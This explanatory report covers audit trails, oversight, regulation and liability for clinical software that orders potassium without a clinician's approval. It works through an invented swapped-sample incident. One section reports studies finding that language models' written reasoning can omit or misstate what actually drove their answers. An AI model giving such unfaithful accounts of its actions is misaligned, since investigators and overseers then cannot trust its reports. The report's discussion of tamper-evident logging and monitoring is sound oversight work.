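| On what data? | Data as the gate saw them at 9:12 | Potassium 3.2 mmol/L (4.1 yesterday); creatinine 83 µmol/L (140 yesterday); filtration rate 87 mL/min; normal magnesium; lists of diagnoses and medicines |
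| By which version? | Model and rules | Ordering rule 2.3; gate rules 1.8; no trained model |
| Within its limits? | Gate checks | Passed all six, with the values used for each |
| Under whose authority? | Permission state | Active on ward 6, under the medical director's approval of March 2 |
| What did it do? | Action | Ordered 24 mmol of oral potassium and a repeat test at 9:12 |
| Did the patient get it? | Delivery confirmation | Record system accepted the order at 9:12; nurse scanned the wristband and gave the dose at 10:20 |
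| What followed? | Repeat test | Sample L3467, taken at 4:30 p.m.; result of 5.4 at 5:25; ward doctor accepted the call at 5:31 |
| Was it right? | Later review | Inappropriate: someone had swapped the labels on two patients' samples |

The investigator starts with the dose. The action and delivery entries show that the software ordered 24 mmol and the nurse gave it once, to the patient named on the order. The version and permission entries show that an approved version was acting on a ward where it was permitted to. The order also passed every gate check, so the fault is probably in the data or the limits themselves.

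In the recorded data, the patient's creatinine appears to have fallen by 40% overnight, which is very unlikely unless the blood came from somebody else. The laboratory uses the sample number to find the tube and the others from the same round, and further tests confirm that the samples were swapped. The patient's true potassium that morning was 4.9 and his filtration rate was 45, so he should not have had the dose. The result of 3.2 belonged to the man in the next bed, who had gone all day without treatment. The gate missed the error because it blocks a dose when creatinine rises but not when it falls sharply, the same gap that appeared when the team wrote the hazard log.

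The laboratory then corrects both charts. Anyone who opens the first patient's chart the next day will see a potassium of 4.9 and may conclude that the gate failed to apply its limits. Only the saved data show what data the gate had at the time. In the worked example from Wu and colleagues, the record holds links to the patient data and a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change. A hash can reveal that a result has been altered but can't restore the old value, so the hospital needs to keep the values themselves or a link to a fixed version of them.

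The man in the next bed would not appear in a log of orders, because the software ordered nothing for him. The system should also record the results it examines but does not act on. The investigator can then use those entries and the saved values to search for other patients whose creatinine changed implausibly overnight.

### Protecting the log from mistakes and tampering

An investigator has to know the sequence of events, but the times come from several computers whose clocks may disagree. If a doctor orders potassium at 9:11 and the software orders it again at 9:12, a software clock that is two minutes slow will record the second order at 9:10, making the doctor's order look like the duplicate. Hospitals avoid this by regularly synchronizing all their systems' clocks with a shared time server.

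The log should also be append-only, which means software can add entries but not change old ones. The dose, the repeat result and the reviewer's verdict are separate entries linked by the order number. If the reviewer later changes the verdict, both versions remain.

To reveal tampering, each entry can include a hash of the one before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

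*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If somebody changes the dose in entry 40 from 24 mmol to 12 mmol, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches it. If they also replace that hash, the one stored with entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

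An administrator with full access to a hash-chained log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* reports a small test of such a log. The software detected a change to the first of four records and refused to add more, but it could not have detected records missing from the end without a reference point outside the log.

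Wu and colleagues therefore recommend regularly publishing the latest hash to an outside witness. They also recommend signing each entry, using storage that nobody can overwrite, and giving the hospital's oversight staff a read-only copy. *Mandato* (2026) proposes that batches of entries be sealed and time-stamped by a trusted service. If the potassium system sent its latest hash to a witness every hour, an administrator could still delete the past hour's entries unnoticed. At 60 orders a day, those entries would usually cover two or three orders.

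Checking the chain takes little computing time. In a bench test, Wu and colleagues verified 100,000 entries in about two-thirds of a second. If each potassium order produced ten entries, 100,000 entries would cover more than five months.

An intact chain can still contain false entries, and it can't show that the software logged every order. The hospital can look for missing entries by comparing the log each night with the pharmacy's own list of potassium orders.

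### Health-record standards for audit

Hospitals don't have to invent a format for all of this. HL7 FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, defines two kinds of record that are useful here:

- **AuditEvent** records that a person or program read, created, changed or deleted something. One would show that the gate read the kidney test at 9:12, and another that it wrote the order.
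- **Provenance** describes where a particular piece of the record came from. Attached to the potassium order, it would name the software as the author and sample L3381 as the source, so a doctor looking at the order could see that no colleague had written it.

IHE, an organization that helps health software work together, publishes a related specification called Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA). Under ATNA, computers prove their identity to each other and send audit messages to a central store. A companion specification aims to keep the computers' clocks within about a second of each other.

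These standards arose largely from the need to know who has viewed or changed a patient's record. They have no built-in fields for a gate check or a permission state, so the potassium team would have to add its own or link to a separate document. US and EU rules on medical AI that changes over time also leave open how to structure a defensible audit trail, according to Afdideh and colleagues.

### What to add for a language-model agent

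If an agent placed the order, the investigator also needs a log of the exact model version and settings, the agent's full instructions, the records it retrieved, and every tool call with its result. These entries can expose errors that aren't visible in the finished order. For example, the tool calls will show whether an agent that wrote "kidney function normal" had opened the kidney test.

Many models also write out their reasoning, but several studies suggest caution in using it to find the cause of an error. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing one sentence of written reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, removing a sentence changed the answer in fewer than 18% of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics problems, the figure was 54%.

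A low figure does not prove the reasoning was false, because another sentence may have made the same point, and some tasks were easy enough to answer without reasoning. The evidence also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models described their real influences much more faithfully than ordinary models, though the comparison covered only one kind of misleading hint.

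Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning omits an important influence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an argument that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than misleading. The difference matters little to an investigator, because the missing influence may have caused the error. The same paper cautions that training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

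Trained prediction models have a similar problem. Software can score how much each input contributed to a prediction, but Al-Horani and Tadesse cite evidence that such scores can mislead and can differ between similar patients.

An investigator should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis, which can be tested by giving the same model version the saved data with one fact changed. If the agent said it ordered potassium because a kidney test was normal, it should not order potassium when the result is changed to show kidney failure. The investigator should run each version several times, because an agent can place different orders from identical data. These tests are impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the hospital should secure continued access in the contract.

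### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, so the maker of a medical system must decide what to record.

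*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone was really supervising. The wording of Article 12 does not settle the point, but the argument makes practical sense. In the potassium record, the time at which the doctor accepted the call is as important as anything the software did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the Act does not require chained hashes or any other cryptographic protection.

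Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires makers to keep the logs they control. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the same of hospitals and other organizations that use their systems. These organizations must also monitor the systems and immediately report any serious incident they identify, first to the maker and then to the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. A system already in use when its deadline arrives is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

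The EU may still reduce the duties on medical devices. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where medical device law already gives equal protection, but this power does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

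In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information and to review those records regularly. The rule was written mainly to protect patients' data, so a hospital could comply and still not know why its software ordered a drug. FDA's Part 11 rules require time-stamped audit trails for electronic records that the agency's other rules oblige companies to keep, such as drug trial data, but they don't usually cover ordinary hospital treatment.

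| Rule | Who keeps the log | Minimum period | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The maker | Six months | From August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital | Six months | From August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals and their contractors | Six years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs | Now |
| FDA Part 11 | Organizations that keep records under FDA rules | As long as the record itself | Now |

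None of these laws requires anyone to audit an AI system's actions as they happen. The duty to immediately report serious incidents comes closest, but it begins only once the hospital has identified one. The United States also has no law that formally requires independent audits of clinical AI, according to Al-Horani and Tadesse.

A six-month retention period is also too short for the potassium system. If reviewers recognize only half of the inappropriate orders, the monitoring chart takes about seven months on average to detect a rise to the unacceptable rate. By then, the hospital could have lawfully deleted the records of the first errors.

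### What a detailed log costs

Storage costs little for a system of this size. If an agent made 27 tool calls for each order and each call returned 20 kilobytes of text, 60 orders a day would produce about 12 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Medical images or continuous heart tracings would take far more space.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the log becomes another copy of the patient's medical history, and more people have a reason to open it. *Mandato* reduces the risk by storing hashes instead of sensitive values, so that the hospital can later reveal a value and prove that it matches the hash. A plain hash would give a potassium result little protection, since anyone could hash every value from 1.0 to 9.9 and see which one matches. The software therefore has to combine the value with a secret random number before hashing it.

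*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that even when entries are encrypted, a longer one may indicate a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes making every entry the same size. For sharing incidents outside the hospital, Wu and colleagues suggest a report containing hashes, version numbers and a short summary instead of the patient's full story.

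Logs are also easy to collect and forget. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes mid-sized companies that have rules on keeping logs but can't show that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the entries. A hospital could run a monthly drill to check whether staff can retrieve them, giving the duty manager a random order number and ten minutes to answer the questions in the potassium record.

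A hospital needs records to show that its staff acted properly, and patients often have years to bring a claim. Managers may still be tempted to record less, because a detailed log can also become evidence against the hospital, for example by showing that an alarm rang for an hour before anyone answered. The hospital should set its retention period before anything goes wrong and suspend deletion as soon as an investigation begins.

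### Whether audit trails help investigators find causes

No published study appears to have tested whether audit trails let investigators find the causes of errors by clinical AI. Wu and colleagues measured how fast their log runs and whether its chain stays intact, but nobody used it to investigate a real incident.

The nearest evidence comes from reports to regulators. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues, which covered 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The reviewers judged the FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective. One reason is that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. Better hospital logs could supply some of the missing information, but the review did not test that.

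A hospital could run the missing experiment in a simulation. It would plant known faults, such as a swapped label, an outdated rule or a duplicate order, and give some investigators the full audit record and others only the patient's chart. It would then compare how many causes each group found and how long they took. It could also identify entries that nobody used and stop collecting them.

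## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

If an investigator traces a wrong order to a gap in the action limits, someone has to close the gap, and someone may have to compensate the patient. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody clearly holds such duties. The paper distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, hospital governance and regulatory oversight. A hospital can satisfy its regulator without assigning anyone to read the drift chart.

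### The governance routine

A hospital needs a list of every model it runs, because nobody can review or switch off software they don't know about. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends starting before purchase. A committee drawn from several professions would define acceptable uses, classify the risk and assign owners, and high-risk software would need a plan for returning to an earlier version. This could be the list's entry for the potassium system, which is invented and is not clinical advice:

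| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Ordering rule 2.3; gate rules 1.8 |
| Approved use | One oral potassium dose and a repeat test, within the action limits, on the listed wards |
| Clinical owner | A named kidney specialist, who answers for the limits |
| Technical owner | A named software manager, who answers for the data feed, the gate and the versions |
| Approval | Medication safety committee, then the medical director |
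| Expiry | Approval ends after 12 months unless the committee renews it |
| Who can switch it off | The nurse in charge, for one ward; the duty manager or on-call pharmacist, for the whole hospital, at any hour |
| Who can switch it back on | The medical director |

The system needs two owners because they notice different problems. A kidney specialist can tell when a new drug belongs on the exclusion list but may not hear that the laboratory has changed its data format. Each owner also needs a named deputy, because a pharmacist who finds only "the digital team" listed won't know whom to phone at 3 a.m.

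An expiry date on the system's permission to act guards against neglect. If the system's owner leaves and nobody takes over, the permission runs out and doctors go back to ordinary alerts.

To close the gap that the swapped blood samples exposed, the hospital would take these steps:

1. The technical owner writes gate version 1.9, which blocks an order if creatinine has fallen by more than 20%.
2. The team runs it on the 43,800 alerts from two years of records and counts how many sound orders it would have blocked.
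3. The clinical safety officer updates the hazard log and the safety case.
4. The committee approves the change, and the technical owner installs version 1.9 while keeping 1.8 available.
5. Clinicians review every order for the next week.

Staff should be able to restrict the software much faster than they can extend its powers. If only the medical director could switch it off, a faulty system would keep placing orders until somebody reached the director. Switching it off unnecessarily makes some extra work for doctors, so the hospital should not blame anyone who does so in good faith.

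### How many hospitals do this

No survey appears to have counted the hospitals that follow this whole routine. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) gives the nearest figures, from a 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a hospital that tested a model once may never have tested it again.

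Local testing can reveal serious failures in a widely used model. Agyei's examples include the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed. When Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

Little research has been published on what happens after clinical AI is launched. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 relevant studies, some of which did not involve live use. The evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and leaned toward radiology. Monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a way of correcting the problems it found. The review did not systematically search for hospitals' internal reports, so it may have missed good routines that hospitals have not published.

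A smaller review of 12 clinical AI studies, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), had a starker result. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" once software goes live is too strong, because researchers may not have described the oversight, and 12 studies can't represent all hospitals. The result is still worrying for software that acts alone, because oversight after launch has to replace the clinician's approval.

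### When US law treats the software as a medical device

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by a law firm, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
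- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that sends a message suggesting oral potassium might meet all four criteria, but software that places the order almost certainly fails the last two, because no professional reviews anything before it acts. FDA slides explaining the agency's current policy describe exempt software as offering information and options, without issuing a treatment directive or replacing the professional's judgment.

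FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out this policy. It was issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The January revision relaxed the rules for software that advises, which can now be exempt even if it gives only one recommendation, but did not extend the exemption to software that acts.

Some advisory software also remains a device because its advice is urgent. Cooley's example is recommendations that need a response within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not settled which decisions are "time critical". Cooley also criticizes the agency for citing only one article, a 2004 aerospace paper, to support its concern about automation bias. Better evidence now exists, including Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, in which few participants noticed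 that an AI was failing.

FDA can authorize software that counts as a device, and has done so for software that reads eye photographs without a specialist and software that adjusts insulin without approval of each dose. A company could seek authorization for a potassium system in the same way. It is less clear how FDA would treat a hospital that wrote the software only for its own wards.

Authorization does not prove that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. A trial of death rates would make little sense for the many devices that only measure or sort images, but it would make sense for software that gives drugs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that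 manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 authorized AI devices, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

### Changing a device without a new submission

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer and the agency agree on certain changes in advance. Afdideh and colleagues describe three parts of such a plan: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. FDA issued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

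For a commercial version of the potassium system that included a trained model to detect contaminated samples, the line might fall here:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model on another year of samples | Probably, if it must pass a fixed test first |
| Adjust the model for a new laboratory analyzer | Probably, if the plan names the adjustment and its limits |
| Lower the kidney limit from 60 to 45 mL/min | Doubtful, because it admits patients at higher risk |
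| Replace the written ordering rule with a language model | Very doubtful |
| Order intravenous potassium | No, because this is a new use |

These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes them as less suitable for unexpected shifts in the behavior of products built on large general-purpose models. The hospital also still needs its own change procedure, because a version that passes the manufacturer's test may fail on local data.

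FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. The agency has done less on monitoring devices in use. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes FDA's frameworks for evaluating real-world performance as still to come. Afdideh and colleagues write that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements, at what levels, should make a manufacturer update or withdraw a model. For now, hospitals and manufacturers have to choose their own thresholds.

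### FDA's questions about software that acts

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. The paper proposes rating each function on two scales. The first runs from giving information to directing someone else's action, then to supervised action and finally to fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The second covers the consequences of relying on the software, according to Covington (2026).

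A language-model agent that ordered potassium would rank near the top of the first scale. Its rank on the second would depend on the action limits, since one small oral dose can do much less harm than an infusion. The paper would not cover the invented system, which follows written rules, although a wrong dose from a rule is just as harmful.

FDA also asks whether AI agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps alone, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review their work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under another idea, the developer of a large model could give FDA confidential information about it, and device makers could refer to that information in their own applications. That could help with silent model updates, because device makers often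 know little about the model they build on.

None of this is policy yet. Comments closed on October 19, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the paper does not settle whether Congress would have to give FDA new powers. Covington expects that formal guidance could be several steps away. It also notes that FDA accepted its first change control plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorized them. The first rules for clinical agents may likewise come from decisions on individual products.

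### State law and hospital orders

Who may order a drug is mainly a matter of state law, and FDA authorization does not settle it. Utah had to waive its rules for the renewal pilot, and a hospital in another state could need a similar waiver. Some doctors want stricter state laws. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March asks it to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

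Standing orders may offer hospitals another route. Medicare's conditions for hospitals allow electronic standing orders and protocols if medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also sign each order promptly in the record, but can do so after treatment has started.

The rule assumes that a member of staff starts the protocol, and it is untested whether software may do so. If it may, the potassium system could act first, but doctors would still have to sign all 60 orders a day. The hospital would avoid the delay but save much less staff time than it had hoped, and doctors might sign without thinking.

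### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which governs the CE mark, puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, though it is unclear whether this includes software whose orders a nurse carries out. Hospitals may make devices for their own use without a CE mark if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* finds that the Regulation does not specify how to study an AI device and that the duties of those who run such studies are unclear.

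The AI Act adds further duties for AI devices that need an outside body's assessment. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the potassium system might escape the Act until the hospital added a trained model. The main duties, apart from logging, are:

- **Risk management.** The maker must identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life.
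- **Human oversight.** The maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice failures, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must give this job to trained people with the authority to do it.
- **Post-market monitoring.** The maker must collect and analyze data on how the system performs in use.
- **Control of changes.** The maker can avoid a new assessment for changes that it described in advance. Afdideh and colleagues note that it remains unclear which other changes are substantial enough to need one.

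The Act's article on human oversight requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits. Software can therefore treat patients without approval of each action if someone can supervise and stop it. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewing six orders out of 60 would count as effective oversight.

Like the logging duties, these will not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. Data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, with stricter conditions for health data, such as the person's explicit consent. A hospital could argue that giving one potassium tablet does not affect a patient significantly, but that argument would be much weaker for giving chemotherapy or discharging a patient.

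### The United Kingdom

The UK is rewriting its rules. An independent commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) has chapters on regulation across a product's life, responsibility throughout the health system, and public trust. Patients, carers and the public had consistently stressed the importance of human oversight.

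The government accepted all 44 on October 6, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It made these commitments:

| Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By the end of December 2026 |
| Consultation on which AI products are medical devices, and in which risk class | To begin in 2027 |
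| Plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |
| Staged authorization | To be explored, with no date |

Staged authorization would let the NHS use promising tools earlier, under close supervision, while it gathers more evidence. The potassium system goes through similar stages inside one hospital. Staged authorization could suit software that acts alone, because some of its risks appear only in use. But the government has not committed to allowing such software, and "close supervision" might mean approval of every action.

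Until the law changes, a hospital has to follow the existing device rules and the NHS standards that require a safety case. For prescription-only drugs, it also needs an authorized human prescriber. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) quotes Rosie Benneyworth, the head of England's health safety investigation body, who welcomes shared responsibility but also wants clear lines of accountability. Hospitals will need both, because people who share a duty can easily leave it to one another.

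| | May software treat a patient without per-action approval? | Main obstacle in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if FDA authorizes the device for that use | State prescribing law and Medicare's signature rule |
| European Union | Yes, with a CE mark and people able to intervene | National prescribing law and limits on automated decisions |
| United Kingdom | No general ban, but no special route either | Rules on prescribing and, for X-rays, on human operators |

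### Why incident reports miss drift

Regulators rely heavily on reports of harm to find out that a device has gone wrong. In the United States, manufacturers must tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

The 943 adverse events that Babic and colleagues reviewed came from this database. For 823 AI devices, that is an average of just over one event per device. The count may be low because the devices were very safe, or because adverse event reports can miss drift. Drift does not count as an adverse event, and it appears only across many patients, while each report describes one event.

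The potassium system shows how large the gap can be. Of the about 21,900 orders it places a year, 219 are inappropriate at the accepted rate of 1%, and 657 at the unacceptable rate of 3%. Suppose one inappropriate order in 500 causes a serious injury, and staff recognize and report every one.

| Rate of inappropriate orders | Inappropriate orders a year | Serious injuries reported |
|---|---|---|
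| 1% | 219 | One every 27 months or so |
| 3% | 657 | One every 9 months or so |

Even after drift tripled the rate, there would be about an even chance of six months passing without a single report. Reporting would probably do worse than this in practice, because staff may blame a patient's abnormal heart rhythm on illness rather than a tablet. Random review of six orders a day would detect the change in 38 days on average.

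Yang and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for a system that keeps running normally while its usefulness declines. They want minimum standards for detecting drift, separate results for different patient groups, and a planned response. Incident reports are still useful because a single one can reveal a rare and serious fault that random review would probably miss.

### Who is liable when no clinician approved the action

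Software cannot pay compensation or lose a license, so a claim has to be against people or organizations. In the swapped-sample case, the patient's potassium rose to 5.4 after a dose he should not have had. Suppose he had also developed a dangerous heart rhythm and sued. Each party could point to another:

| Party | Case against them | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The gate accepted an implausible fall in creatinine | The hospital approved the limits and supplied false data |
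| Hospital | It removed the doctor's approval, and someone on its staff swapped the labels | It had tested the system, and a doctor might also have missed the error |
| Supervising clinician | They were responsible for reviewing the software's orders | They reviewed a random 10%, and this order was not among them |

If the hospital built the software, it would also be responsible for the developer's part. A hazard log helps the hospital's defense only if staff act on the hazards they record. This log could count against the hospital, because the team noticed the creatinine gap while writing it, and a lawyer would ask why the software went live before anyone had closed the gap.

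Opinions differ on who should be most responsible. Pan and colleagues want a physician to sign for each treatment, with the hospital and the developer responsible for their own parts. The American Medical Association also divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organizations. It argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of the technology is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The association represents physicians, who would benefit from this division, but its argument is sound when no physician saw the order.

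Yang and colleagues doubt that responsibility can always be divided so neatly. Harm may come from a combination of the model's design, local settings and how staff use the model, with no single part clearly at fault. The swapped labels caused harm only because the gate had a gap and no doctor saw the order.

Naming a supervising clinician does not solve this. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls human oversight insufficient if clinicians lack the time to examine the software's output or can't reliably detect its errors. A clinician who reviews six orders a day can fairly be held responsible for those six and for any urgent call they accept. Holding them liable for the other 54 would give the hospital someone to blame but would not make patients safer. The hospital has the strongest reason to accept responsibility for those 54 orders, because it controls the staffing and decided to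 remove approval.

No published court decision appears to settle who pays when a hospital's AI places an order that no clinician approved. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, analyzed 51 US decisions about injuries involving software, few of which concerned AI. A patient's chances of winning a claim against a manufacturer may depend on how FDA authorized the device. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through the agency's strictest review, but generally not claims over devices cleared because they resemble an existing product, which include most AI devices.

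European law will soon become more favorable to patients under a new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly includes software and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm. The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. National law still determines whether a hospital was negligent in letting the software act alone.

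Insurers are only beginning to adapt. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI in the Utah pilot, but one policy for a narrow service doesn't show that insurers would cover automatic orders on hospital wards. Before the potassium system goes live, the hospital should get its insurer's written agreement to cover orders that no clinician approved. If the hospital buys the software, its contract should also require the supplier to announce every update and specify who pays if an update is faulty.

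A patient can't seek compensation without knowing what happened, so Agyei's framework includes ways to inform patients and provide redress, though the law does not yet require every step. In the swapped-sample case, someone would have to tell both patients. The first man needs to know that software ordered his potassium using another patient's blood result. The man in the next bed went untreated all day, and his chart contains no wrong order that would lead him to ask why.
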